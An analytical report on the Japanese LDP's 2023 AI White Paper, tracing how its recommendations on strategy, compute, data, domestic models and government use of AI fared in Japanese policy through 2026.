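# The LDP's 2023 AI White Paper and What Japan's Government Did With It

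## Who wrote the white paper, and the AI Strategy Council that followed

"The AI White Paper: Japan's National Strategy in the New Era of AI" is a set of policy proposals that Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) published in April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A party project team chaired by lower-house member Masaaki Taira drafted it with help from outside lawyers. Its 30 recommendations, which are not legally binding, cover national strategy, AI models, data, computing power, the use of AI in government and business, regulation and international rules. The party gave the white paper to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida on 9 May 2023. Two days later, Kishida attended the first meeting of the AI Strategy Council, a new government panel of outside experts. A year later, the party announced that most of the paper's recommendations had been carried out.

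### What a party white paper is

In Japan a white paper (*hakusho*) is usually a ministry's regular report on its own field. The LDP instead used the English term for a proposal from the party to the government. The project team belonged to the party's digital headquarters, then under Takuya Hirai. The cover of the LDP's *デジタル・ニッポン２０２３* (2023), the headquarters' yearly "Digital Nippon" proposal, places the headquarters under the Policy Research Council, the party's policy-making organ. The council's approval turns the work of a few members into the party's position. Taira announced the approval on social media, writing that the AI white paper and a companion paper on web3 (blockchain-based internet services) "are now LDP policies". The personal site of nishio has a machine translation of his post, along with the party's news item on the handover to Kishida.

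A ruling party's proposal isn't binding, but ministries have good reason to read it. The LDP has led nearly every government since 1955, and by long custom a cabinet bill goes through the party's Policy Research Council before it reaches parliament. The summary version of the LDP digital headquarters' yearly proposal, *デジタル・ニッポン2023* (2023), credits the headquarters' earlier proposals with two basic laws, on cybersecurity and on the use of public and private data, and with the creation of the Digital Agency. This is the party's own account, and it shows only that these things happened after the party asked for them.

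People also move between the party and the government. In May 2025 Taira, by then Minister for Digital Transformation, received that year's proposal from the party headquarters where he had run the AI project team, according to the Digital Agency's *We received a proposal on "Digital Nippon 2025"* (2025). The agency's *Received a Proposal on "Digital Nippon 2026" from the Liberal Democratic Party* (2026) records that his successor, Hisashi Matsumoto, received the next proposal a year later.

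The white paper's project team thought that foundation models had spread so fast that the assumptions behind Japan's soft-law approach to AI needed re-examining. A foundation model is an AI model that developers first train on a large body of general data and then adapt, through further training, to many different tasks. The best known are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Soft law means guidelines and standards that companies follow without legal compulsion, as opposed to hard law, which means binding statutes and regulations. Japan had relied on soft law for AI since 2019, and *Norms in New Technological Domains*, which the American think tank CSIS wrote after the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, still describes Japan's policy as a "soft-law approach".

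### Seven hearings in seven weeks

The project team started work on 3 February 2023 and held its seventh and last hearing on 23 March. Its full draft, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), is dated 30 March and marked "strictly confidential". It is now on Taira's website.

The draft lists the team's guests. The Cabinet Office, the Digital Agency and the lawyer Hiroyuki Sanbe spoke first, about the state of AI policy in Japan and abroad. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo, and Kazuto Ataka of Keio University spoke about national strategy on 17 February. A trade association for AI contract-review software and the Digital Agency followed. In March the team heard Joichi Ito of the Chiba Institute of Technology, Kojin Oshiba of the AI security company Robust Intelligence, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, Toru Nishikawa of the AI company Preferred Networks, Microsoft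 Japan, the computer scientist Koiti Hasida, and Ren Ito of the image-model company Stability AI.

A working group helped sort out the issues and write the text. It had four lawyers, including Sanbe and Jun Okada. The draft also listed a member from the consultancy McKinsey, who is not on the final list.

Hardly anything changed between the draft and the final version. The summary slides, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), come from a file of 13 April and contain the same 30 recommendations in nearly the same words. In one small change, the concern about "language bias" in training data became one about "data bias", and the call to supply Japanese-language data became a call for data related to Japan.

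Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met the project team on 10 April 2023, according to the meeting list in the LDP's follow-up paper, *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024). The draft was already eleven days old. His visit may have made the subject more visible, but none of the 30 recommendations came from it.

The guests were academics, officials, lawyers and people who build or sell AI. Nobody came from a union, a consumer group or an organisation of artists or writers, although the team later made recommendations about retraining workers and about how intellectual property law applies to generative AI. In its recommendation on intellectual property, the team described creators as the "content industry", one of Japan's strengths, which guidelines should help to grow. With different guests, the team might have made a recommendation about consent or payment. It held 33 more meetings between April 2023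 and March 2024, mostly with technology companies, ministries, local governments and researchers. The list of those meetings does not include unions, consumer groups or organisations of artists or writers either.

In May 2023 the LDP appointed ten people in their twenties as "reverse mentors", juniors who advise their seniors, to sit in on the digital headquarters' meetings. In their October 2023 report (飯田, 氏家 and colleagues, in *自由民主党のデジタル政策に関する提言集*), the mentors praised the discussions but found it unclear how the politicians chose their experts. They accepted that members talk more freely behind closed doors, but warned that secrecy could make the party look undemocratic, as if it wanted to push policy through without showing it to the public. They credited the AI project team with publishing its meeting materials, which other teams did not do. The mentors arrived after the white paper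 was out and did not see the seven hearings, so their complaint fits those hearings but is evidence only about the headquarters' general habits.

### A new strategy and a "control tower"

The white paper's first recommendation asks the government to urgently review its existing efforts and write a new basic strategy for the era of foundation models. This was partly because the government had no plans for an AI Strategy 2023. It had published an "AI Strategy" in 2019 and updated it since, most recently as AI Strategy 2022, and the project team believed these updates had driven policy and kept track of it. For 2023, officials planned only to describe progress on AI in one chapter of the Integrated Innovation Strategy, a broader yearly document on science and technology.

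The team contrasted this with signs that Japan was behind. A Swiss business school had ranked the country 29th of 63 for digital competitiveness. Japan accounted for 1.5% of papers at a leading computer-vision conference, compared with 45% for China and 21% for the United States. About 21% of Japanese companies used AI, compared with 44% of American ones. The United States, Britain and India had also announced large public programmes.

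The team's second recommendation was that the government name a *shireitō* ("control tower") for AI policy, which in Japanese politics means a body that steers the ministries from the centre. The team wanted this body to have more staff, draw on experts and businesses at home and abroad, and consider research, the economy, infrastructure, skills and national security together. It also wanted a strategy whose content and scale would give Japan an edge over other countries.

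### The Council's first forty minutes

The AI Strategy Council first met at the Prime Minister's Office on 11 May 2023, from 9:30 to 10:10 a.m. Its minutes, *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), list eight members. Matsuo was the chair. The others were Arisa Ema and Yoshihiro Kawahara of the University of Tokyo, Okada, Kitano, Yohei Sadoshima of the manga and fiction agency Cork, Kunihiro Tanaka of the cloud company Sakura Internet, and Shinichi Yamaguchi, who studies disinformation. Sadoshima gave the council at least one member who worked with creators. Sanae Takaichi, later Prime Minister, attended as science minister.

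Hideki Murai, an adviser to the Prime Minister, presented a list of issues, and the members commented in turn. Kishida then told the AI Strategy Team, a group of ministry officials under Murai, to work quickly across a wide range of fields to make the most of AI's potential and deal with its risks. The results were to feed into international rule-making and existing government documents. The first document he named was the Integrated Innovation Strategy, which the project team had considered too limited a place for AI policy.

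The white paper could have influenced the Council's creation before its formal handover on 9 May. The text had been public since April, and the Cabinet Office and the Digital Agency had attended the project team's first hearing in February, so officials had weeks to see what it would propose. The handover can't have brought the Council about by itself, because two days was too little time to assemble eight experts and several ministers. Kishida also spoke of the AI Strategy Team as a body that already existed. The Cabinet Office briefed the project team about the Council on the day it first met.

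Three of the council's eight members had been involved in the white paper. Matsuo and Kitano had spoken at the hearings, and Okada had worked on the text. The selection of Matsuo and Kitano is weak evidence of a link, since any Japanese government setting up an AI panel in 2023 would probably have thought of them. Okada's is stronger evidence. The minutes don't attribute remarks, but one speaker said that sensible regulation might deal with serious human rights violations, threats to national security and interference in democracy, which are the three classes of risk in the white paper. The remarks seem to follow the order of the membership list, which would make this speaker Okada. A few turns later, someone compared generative AI to the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and the internet, a comparison that the project team had quoted from Kitano near the start of the white paper.

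The white paper does not appear in the minutes, however, and Kishida gave other reasons for acting. He cited AI's potential and risks, and the need for Japan to lead on common rules as that year's president of the G7 group of rich democracies. ChatGPT's sudden popularity would have forced any government to address AI. Most likely, the white paper was one of several reasons the government acted, and its ideas reached the Council mainly through people who had helped to shape them.

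### What the Council made of the two requests

The Council issued its first policy statement on 26 May, fifteen days after it first met. The members wrote the Tentative Summary (*AI に関する暫定的な論点整理*, AI Strategy Council 2023) as experts, for the government's reference, and it was not a government decision. It doesn't cite the LDP's white paper, although an annex on other countries mentions a British one. The omission is only weak evidence that the LDP's paper didn't influence the Council, since a government panel has its own reasons to keep its distance from a party document.

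The members largely rejected the first recommendation. They wrote that AI Strategy 2022 and the 2019 "Social Principles of Human-Centric AI" had already set out the government's basic strategy and ideas. Although they said the moment called for a bold strategy, they would keep both documents and sort out the new risks and questions that generative AI had raised.

The Council also reversed the project team's order of subjects, which had run from building models to regulation. It began with seven areas of risk, including copyright infringement and job losses, followed by the use of AI and then its development.

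The members addressed the control tower in a single sentence near the end. They noted the argument for a stronger centre and partly accepted it, saying that the government should make policy around the Council and the AI Strategy Team, with the ministries cooperating. Japan now had a recognisable centre for AI policy, but it consisted of an advisory panel and a group of working-level officials.

The government took two more years to legislate for a body much closer to what *shireitō* normally means. The AI Strategy Council's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025) records the science minister, Minoru Kiuchi, acknowledging at the Council's fourteenth meeting that its interim report of February 2025 had laid the groundwork for a bill. Five of the eight founding members attended, including Matsuo and Okada. The bill became the AI Promotion Act. The official outline, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*,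 provides for an AI Strategy Headquarters led by the Prime Minister, with every cabinet minister as a member. The Headquarters can ask other public bodies for cooperation.

The act also requires a national plan. Takaichi's cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan in December 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *LDP to Invest 1 Trillion Yen in AI Development Over 5 Years*. This was 32 months after the project team had asked for a national strategy "urgently". The Cabinet Office (2026) wrote in the plan's English text that Japan must "build and execute a national strategy for AI".

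The second AI Basic Plan followed within seven months of the first. The Headquarters settled the draft on 10 July 2026 and the cabinet approved it on 14 July, the date on the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026). The government intends to update the plan every year for the foreseeable future, resuming the annual updates that stopped after AI Strategy 2022.

Under the second plan, the government is to gather AI expertise in the Headquarters and set up a way to keep laws and guidelines under review. At the meeting on 10 July, Takaichi promised to use outside technical talent and build a government structure for AI on a par with other countries', according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *人工知能戦略本部* (2026). Her promise suggests she thought the existing structure wasn't good enough. By mid-2026 the government had written the strategy and named the control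 tower, but the extra staff and expertise that the project team had wanted for it were still partly at the planning stage.

### The party marks its own work

Long before any of this, in its follow-up paper of April 2024, the LDP wrote that most of the 2023 recommendations had been realised, and it gave the creation of the Council and the AI Strategy Team as an example. The English summary, the LDP's *AI White Paper 2024* (2024), calls the 2023 white paper "The Big Bang of AI in Japan". A chart in the Japanese text makes a weaker claim, listing most of the recommendations as "realised or under way".

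At that point Japan had neither the AI Basic Plan nor the Headquarters, and the Council had declined to replace the old strategy. In the same paper the party asked the government to strengthen its control tower and give the AI Strategy Team a larger secretariat. It was counting the second recommendation as done while repeating it. By May 2026 the party had moved on to a new goal. The LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), by its subcommittee on AI and web3, proposed what the English edition, *AI White Paper 2.0*, calls "Structural Transformation toward an AI-Driven Nation".

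The 2024 claim combines two claims that need separate tests. The first is that the government did what the white paper recommended, at roughly the scale it asked for. Depending on the recommendation's wording, a committee, a budget line or a guideline may count. The second is that the white paper contributed to the government's action. The fact that the white paper came first is weak evidence of this, because in the spring of 2023 ministries, companies and other governments were all reacting to ChatGPT and often wanted the same things. Better evidence would be a citation, borrowed wording, or a request so specific that nobody else was making it.

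## Building models, data and computing power

Ten of the white paper's 30 recommendations are about developing AI: four on models and the people who build them, four on data, and two on computing power. The project team wanted Japan both to build on foreign foundation models and to develop its own, but it expected results from the foreign models much sooner.

### Foreign models now, Japanese ones later

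In the LDP's draft, the team wrote that Japanese companies and researchers should start from the leading foreign models or partner with their makers. It argued that they would learn the technology quickly by selling products based on it, and might find uses that Japan could export. The team also wanted the government to keep funding the basic ability to develop foundation models in Japan, partly to give young researchers and engineers experience. It did not expect this to produce a Japanese rival to GPT-4 soon, and many of the experts it consulted agreed that building a competitive model with domestic resources alone would be difficult in the short term.

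Matsuo's slides for his February 2023 talk to the team help explain their caution. He charted the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) in each year's models. The count had risen from 94 million in a well-known 2018 language model to 540 billion in Google's PaLM.

Akihisa Shiozaki, the project team's executive director, explained the policy at a Tokyo conference that summer. According to a CNET Japan headline, translated in nishio's *We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore*, he said that Japan would not build the Yamato again. The Yamato was one of the two heaviest battleships ever built, but carriers had already made such ships obsolete by the time American aircraft sank it in 1945. Shiozaki presumably meant that a giant state-built "Japanese ChatGPT" might be out of date before it was finished. A speaker at the Council's first meeting had made this point directly,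 warning that a state project planned then would face a completely different field in a year or two.

The team recommended only that the government "continue" to invest in and support domestic models. The team specified no sum, model or date, so almost any budget line would satisfy the recommendation. Its other two requests in this group were for more training of AI specialists and an "AI hub" where companies could meet people with the technical skills to solve their problems.

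### How much compute the white paper meant

The project team wanted the government to expand domestic computing power and create a new way for companies and public bodies to share it, modeled on the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI). ABCI is a supercomputer that the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) has made available to outside users since 2018. The team also asked for support for the chip industry, especially the design of high-performance chips.

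To support the request, the White Paper cited recent research as finding that foundation models improve dramatically at 10²² to 10²⁴ "Training FLOPS", the total number of arithmetic operations in one training run. The English version wrongly gives this as "1022 to 1024" operations per second, dropping the superscripts and treating the total as a speed.

Dividing that total by a computer's speed gives the training time. At a sustained 10¹⁷ operations per second, a run of 10²² operations takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. A run of 10²⁴ takes 10 million seconds, or about 116 days.

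In 2023 ABCI had a theoretical peak of about 8.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at the reduced precision common in AI training. Most of that came from older chips. Its 960 newer chips, Nvidia A100s, had a combined peak of about 3 × 10¹⁷. Large training runs often reach only a third to a half of peak, and at a third the A100s would have run at about 10¹⁷, the speed in the example. At that speed, AIST would have had to give one customer all of the A100s for almost four months to reach the top of the white paper's range.

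AIST offered less than that. Under a programme for building language models, users could reserve 40 to 80 nodes for at most 60 days, according to *How AI will transform Science, Technology and Innovation* (2024), from the education ministry, MEXT. Each of the newer nodes had eight A100s. Eighty of these nodes, running at a third of their peak speed for the full 60 days, would do about 3.5 × 10²³ operations, roughly what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4, released two weeks before the date on the white paper's draft, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the top of the range.

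The team didn't name the research behind its figure. It was most likely *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Jason Wei and colleagues plotted models' test scores against the compute used to train them. On some tasks, scores stayed near chance for small models, then rose sharply for larger ones. On a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, for example, models trained with about 10²² operations scored no better than chance, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ scored well above it.

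Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied at the end of April 2023 in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score 0.1%, one that gets each right 80% of the time will score 11%, and one at 95% will score 60%. Accuracy per digit improves steadily, but the score rises sharply. When the researchers gave GPT-3 partial credit on arithmetic, its sharp jumps became smooth curves.

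Their reply came too late for the white paper, and it weakens only part of the team's argument. If there is no sharp threshold, a country with a modest budget needn't fear that every training run below 10²² is wasted. But steady gains are still a reason to buy compute, and some practical tasks, such as adding up an invoice, do require every digit to be right.

### The foreign spending behind the alarm

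The AI White Paper listed three foreign programmes as evidence that other governments were moving fast. One was a January 2023 proposal by a US expert task force to spend $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, a platform for AI compute and data. The AI White Paper described this as a plan the United States had announced, but Congress did not approve the money. The National Science Foundation instead started a pilot in January 2024, with companies providing much of the computing time and credit.

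In its March 2023 budget, Britain announced £900 million for an exascale supercomputer and a separate AI research facility. The team's Japanese text fairly describes this as money for supercomputing, with the aim of building a British language model, but the LDP's English summary, *The AI White Paper* (2023), presents it as money for language-model development. A new British government shelved the exascale machine in August 2024, then revived it in June 2025 with up to £750 million. A smaller AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, entered full service in July 2025.

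India had promised three AI research centres and what it hoped would be one of the world's largest datasets. In October 2024 its government named the centres, for health, agriculture and sustainable cities, with about $120 million in funding over several years. Its larger effort, the IndiaAI Mission of March 2024, came after the white paper and was worth about $1.25 billion.

The comparison made foreign governments look more committed than they were. Japan should have worried about private investment instead. In January 2023, the month of the American proposal, news reports put Microsoft's new investment in OpenAI at $10 billion.

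### The Council's answer

The AI Strategy Council's Tentative Summary supported domestic development more firmly than the white paper had. The council wanted Japan to build up basic research and development in generative AI "as quickly as possible". It wrote that the most important thing the government could do was provide compute and data, which it called the infrastructure of AI development. It said private firms should build the models, because speed mattered and the state might become a bottleneck. It also said companies that took public support should accept more responsibility for dealing with risks.

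The members judged that Japan's supply of compute fell "overwhelmingly" short of demand. They also warned that electricity would be the next problem once the chips arrived. The white paper's section on compute did not make this point.

Some of this came from the AI Strategy Council's first meeting, according to its minutes. One speaker accepted foreign models for the short term but wanted Japan to build at least one model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and study how it worked. Otherwise, the speaker said, officials would be writing safety rules for a black box. Another speaker pointed to a ¥4.7 trillion trade deficit in information services, complained that the more Japan digitised, the poorer it became, and wanted cloud infrastructure in Japan that could handle large language models. This was almost certainly Kunihiro Tanaka of Sakura Internet, since the speaker mentioned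 listing a company 18 years earlier and working with the software industry's association.

At the same meeting, the economy minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, promised to expand ABCI and subsidise private compute with money from the previous year's supplementary budget. Parliament had passed that budget in December 2022, two months before the project team existed, so the white paper can't have led to this first round of funding, though it may have influenced how much the government spent later.

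Within weeks, domestic development also appeared in the draft of the government's Integrated Innovation Strategy, which the project team had thought too narrow for AI policy. Digital Watch's *Japan’s draft Integrated Innovation Strategy 2023* reports that the government meant to strengthen Japan's ability to develop generative AI.

### ABCI, cloud subsidies and GENIAC

The economy ministry approved its first AI cloud subsidy in June 2023, five weeks after the Council's first meeting. The subsidy gave Sakura Internet up to ¥6.8 billion towards about 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In April 2024 the ministry approved up to ¥72.5 billion more for five companies, including about ¥50 billion for Sakura. SoftBank received up to ¥42.1 billion the following month.

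Tanaka was advising the government on AI while his company was the largest winner in the ministry's main round of compute subsidies. The programme came from a 2022 economic security law and predated the Council, so he hadn't helped create it as a member. Few Japanese companies were able or willing to buy chips on that scale. His position was still awkward for the Council, because its main advice on development was that the government should pay for compute.

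AIST's new machine went into full service in January 2025. *ABCI 3.0* (2024), by Ryousei Takano and colleagues, describes 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips with a peak speed of 6.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, about seven times that of the old system. Running at a third of its peak speed, the whole machine could do the white paper's 10²⁴ operations in less than six days.

However, companies that share ABCI 3.0 and similar machines with academic users can struggle to get steady access at the scale and for the length of time they need, according to *SAKURAONE* (2026), the paper on Sakura's own system. Sakura sells the alternative, so it has an interest in saying this, but the complaint is plausible because a company training a model for months needs reliable access to chips throughout.

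The ministry also responded by launching GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, in February 2024. GENIAC pays much of developers' cloud computing costs, usually for about six months. The first round had 10 projects, the second 20 and the third 24. GENIAC also arranges meetings between developers and companies that have data or problems to solve. These meetings are the closest the government came to the "AI hub".

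One of the first ten places went to the university laboratory of Matsuo, the Council's chair, so he, like Tanaka, benefited from spending the Council had recommended. Much of the early computing power came from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The government was building up Japanese models by paying for time on American clouds, which fits the white paper's advice about foreign platforms better than the Council's worries about the digital deficit.

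These programmes make computing power the project team's clearest success in this part of the white paper. The government expanded the national machine the team had named and gave companies new ways to get time on others. The evidence that the party influenced these decisions is weaker, because the ministry, the Council and industry all wanted the same thing, and the first funding came before the white paper.

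The record on chips is similar. By spring 2025 the government had approved about ¥1.7 trillion for Rapidus, a company set up to make advanced chips in Hokkaido. This is far more than it spent on any other request in this group. But officials had announced support for Rapidus in November 2022, before the project team's first hearing.

### Japanese text

The team supported its case for more data about Japan with examples such as foreign image generators that made poor pictures of Japanese scenes. Japanese was also scarce in text data. In *LLM-JPでのmdx活用について*, presented at a workshop in December 2023, Suzuki (2023) showed OpenAI's count of the languages in GPT-3's training data. English made up about 93% of the words and Japanese about 0.1%. The count is rough because Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

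The team made four requests on data. It asked the government to use the next revision of its data strategy to make public and private data easier for AI developers to use, with standard formats. It also asked the government to archive the data that ministries and local governments hold and settle the rules for passing it on. The third request was that the government lead the creation of a Japanese text corpus and supply suitable data to foundation models, including foreign ones. The fourth was that it improve the training data for AI that writes source code, because Japan was short of programmers.

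Offering Japanese data to foreign companies follows from the decision to rely on their models. If Japanese firms were going to build on GPT-4, they needed it to be accurate about Japan. When Sam Altman met the team in April 2023, he said OpenAI could give Japanese data more weight in training.

The Council wanted national research institutes to take the lead on Japanese text, but it did not mention source code. Two of them took that lead. The communications ministry's research institute, NICT, had been collecting Japanese web pages for years, and in July 2023 it announced a 40-billion-parameter model trained on 350 gigabytes of Japanese text. The National Institute of Informatics came to host LLM-jp, an open-model project that researchers had started in May 2023 and that had more than 800 members by December. LLM-jp published its training text and methods as well as its models, so other developers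 could use the text.

Three years after the white paper, the government had helped to produce a good supply of Japanese text but was still writing the rules for opening its own data. In May 2026 a bill to let private developers use data held by national agencies was before parliament, and the LDP was asking the Digital Agency to write guidelines for the priority areas once the bill passed. The party also complained that the factory and sensor data needed for robots was scattered across individual companies.

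### The models that came out of it

In December 2024, LLM-jp finished the model that most directly met the Council's request. It has 172 billion parameters, almost exactly the GPT-3 size that a speaker had asked for at the first Council meeting. LLM-jp trained it from scratch, using compute from GENIAC, on 2.1 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which here gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, just above the white paper's range. The model beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT released two years earlier, on the institute's Japanese tests.

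Other teams started from foreign models. AIST and the Institute of Science Tokyo began Swallow by training Meta's Llama further on Japanese text. In June 2026 the start-up Sakana AI launched Fugu, a service that divides work among other companies' language models and combines the results. Asia Times reports Sakana AI's claim that Fugu beat Anthropic's Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 on some planning, coding and testing tasks. It also reports one estimate that Fugu cost up to five times as much as Claude Opus 4.8. Fugu is perhaps the Japanese product that best supports the white paper's advice to build on foreign models.

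Preferred Networks, whose president had spoken at the hearings, kept building its own models. On the day Fugu launched, it released PLaMo 3.0 Prime, a Japanese-language model for business users, reportedly at less than half the price of comparable foreign models. SoftBank's model-building subsidiary focused on size. In *SB Intuitionsにおける開発動向及び国産LLMの必要性*, its head, 丹波 (Hironobu Tamba, 2024), reported good progress in November 2024 towards a model with 390 billion parameters.

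The government is also trying to become a customer for Japanese models. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* announces a trial in which officials will use Japanese models on a Japanese cloud. Asia News Network's *Japan to develop domestic AI model with government support* describes another plan, under which Japanese organisations would handle everything from the training data to the data centres, and Sakura Internet would provide the finished model.

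None of this made Japan a rival to the leading American developers in general-purpose models, and Shiozaki did not want it to be one. In January 2026, he said that Japan would not compete head-to-head with GPT or Claude, and that Japanese models trained for specific uses would complement them (Kwaak, 2026, *Japan not seeking domestic AI replacement of US foundation models*).

### From "sovereign AI" to "AI sovereignty"

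The party turned this into a doctrine in its white paper of May 2026. The LDP's subcommittee argued that "Sovereign AI" was too narrow a goal if it meant only owning a Japanese general-purpose model. It proposed "AI sovereignty" instead, meaning enough control over the whole chain of chips, compute, data, models and services that no single country or company could coerce Japan. The subcommittee rejected "Made-in-Japan Fundamentalism". It said that defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and frontier research would need systems that Japan could control or replace, but that in other fields companies should use the best technology in the world.

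This extends the 2023 policy well beyond models, and for a different reason. In 2023 the project team mostly feared that Japan would fall behind. By 2026 the party also feared that Japan would be cut off, and it wanted other countries to depend on Japan in return. It cited Japan's 78% share of the world market for photoresist, a light-sensitive material used in chipmaking, and its 53% share of the market for silicon wafers. The party also now called electricity "national infrastructure", though the 2023 section on computing power hadn't mentioned it.

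The largest project under the new policy is Noetra, a company founded by SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda to work with AIST on models for robots and other machines. The government chose it in June 2026. Asia Times puts the subsidy at ¥387.3 billion this fiscal year, about $2.4 billion, and around ¥1 trillion over five years. Japan thus plans to spend nearly as much on Noetra in one year as the American task force had wanted over six years. Tamba, who left SoftBank to run Noetra, calls the company a "last chance" for Japan (Stan, 2026).

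Noetra had 44 investors by July, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). It plans to build a reasoning model first, then one that also handles images, video and audio by fiscal 2028, and one that understands physical space by fiscal 2030. It will start on rented Japanese machines and later use about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips of its own, so this sovereign model will still depend on an American supplier. The party's definition allows that if Japan could find a substitute, but Nvidia would be hard to replace for now.

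The goals also conflict. Noetra isn't trying to compete with OpenAI in general-purpose AI, and its own computing centre won't open until June 2028. Yet the party's 2026 paper calls for the same government programme to match the top models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking of general-purpose models, by 2027.

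## Using AI in government, companies and schools

Thirteen of the white paper's recommendations are about getting people to use AI, six in national and local government, five in companies and two in schools. About half required only a document or an event, such as a guideline, a survey or a hackathon. The others required officials, managers or teachers to work differently, which took much longer.

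### How far behind Japan was

IMD, a Swiss business school, ranked Japan 29th of 63 for digital competitiveness in 2022. In its draft, the LDP's project team added that Japan had come last on some items, including the use of data. IMD bases that item on a survey in which executives rate their own country, so it partly measures their pessimism. The team's figures for companies' use of AI, which put Japan at about half the American level, came from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency. They predate ChatGPT and cover all kinds of AI, so they don't measure the use of the foundation models that had alarmed the team.

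Japan hardly moved in the next two rankings, coming 32nd of 64 in 2023 and 31st of 67 in 2024. In November 2026 the school published a redesigned version, IMD's *World Digital and AI Ranking 2026* (2026). It has 88 indicators, many of them new, and its results can't be compared directly with the previous year's, according to ThaiPublica's *TMA เปิดผล “WDAIR 2026”* (2026). Japan does better on an index that gives more weight to research, investment and talent. Taiwan News reports that The Observer's AI index puts it between 11th and 20th in the world.

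Surveys of AI use are more relevant to the team's concerns. In the communications ministry's 2025 white paper, about 55% of the Japanese companies surveyed used generative AI for some of their work, compared with more than 90% in the United States, Germany and China. About 27% of individuals in Japan had used it, up from 9% a year earlier, compared with 69% in the United States.

### Why the government was to go first

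The project team wanted the state to be a "launch customer" for AI, a term from aviation for the airline that places the first big order for a new aircraft. That order gives the manufacturer money and early feedback, and it reassures other airlines. The team hoped that if ministries took the risk of trying AI, local governments and companies would follow. It also thought that a country with fewer workers and tight public finances had to automate what it could.

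The team's first request was for a study of what other governments were doing with AI. Its examples included Denmark, which used machine learning to flag company accounts that looked wrong or fraudulent, and Estonia, which had an online assistant that answered citizens' questions.

The AI Strategy Council agreed in its Tentative Summary that the government should go first in using AI. The Digital Agency was still making this argument in May 2026, citing an old Chinese proverb, "start with Kai", which means that whoever wants a great change should begin with themselves.

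But a launch customer mostly helps the companies it buys from, and for three years the government bought mainly American models. MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027* (2026) summarises a Digital Agency survey of government bodies as of September 2025. About 10% of those using generative AI had systems for searching particular data or doing particular administrative tasks. The rest used general-purpose models from Amazon and Anthropic. The agency signed the contracts for its trial of Japanese models only in May 2026, with NTT Data, SoftBank, NEC, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks.

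The Digital Agency planned to invite bids for Japanese models in November 2026 and buy the best of them for the fiscal year starting in April 2027. In its slides of September 2026, the agency said it would choose models by performance, wherever they come from, but also committed itself to promoting Japanese ones. If the Japanese models do badly in its tests, it may have to choose between these aims.

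### Cautious trials in 2023

The project team wanted ministries to start several pilots at once and show results quickly. It suggested that AI could draft answers to parliamentary questions, help write laws, analyse official statistics, take minutes, check application forms for mistakes and deal with enquiries from the public.

The ministries' first step was to agree, on 8 May 2023, that staff must not enter confidential information into public services such as ChatGPT and needed permission to enter other information. The party gave Kishida the white paper the next day.

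Later that month the AI Strategy Council reported that several ministries were running trials with public information only. The Digital Agency and the government's personnel office were also planning workshops, an "ideathon" at which officials would suggest uses, and small tests of whether the ideas worked. These plans largely met the white paper's request for a hackathon. The Council had no results to report yet, and the trials could not show whether AI would help with the confidential papers that officials spend much of their day on.

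The Council had one example of a service for the public. The city of Mitoyo, in western Japan, was working with Matsuo's university laboratory on a chatbot that told residents how to sort their rubbish. The Council saw this as the sort of small improvement that would add up. Mitoyo tested the chatbot that year and would keep it only if 99% of its answers were correct. It reached about 94%, and in December the city gave up on a full launch.

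A resident who gets one of the six wrong answers in every hundred about rubbish has no easy way to notice the mistake, and the city would still have needed staff to take the calls. An official who uses AI for a first draft, however, can check it before anyone else sees it, which is probably why ministries went furthest with AI for their own staff. The Digital Agency ran a technical trial in fiscal 2023, which it describes in *2023年度 デジタル庁・行政における生成AIの適切な利活用に向けた技術検証を実施しました*.

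### Drafting an answer to parliament

The project team put drafting parliamentary answers first on its list of AI pilots. The economy ministry had announced an experiment with the same idea in December 2016, before ChatGPT existed. The idea appeals because the work is laborious and often done at short notice. A member's office tells the ministries what the member will ask, often on the evening before the session. Officials then settle which bureau should answer, look up what ministers have said before, check the law and the latest figures, write a draft, and get it approved by their superiors and any other ministry involved. In the morning they brief the minister. According to a government survey in late 2022, officials finished the drafts at about 3 a.m. on average.

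A language model could do some of the searching and write a first draft. But on its own, it writes from what it learned in training and may invent past statements by ministers. That is dangerous because a minister's answer has to match earlier ones, and the opposition will look for inconsistencies.

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. A program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and passes them to the model, which writes a draft based on them. The official can then check the draft against the passages. The Digital Agency has been assembling such a collection for government use, with more than 18 million pages in about 360,000 files, including almost 80 years of the official gazette. A model that could take in a million characters at a time could process less than a hundredth of 1% of the collection's some 15.5 billion characters at once,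 so the draft depends heavily on what the search finds. If the search misses last month's change of policy, the model can write a fluent draft, with genuine references, in support of the old policy.

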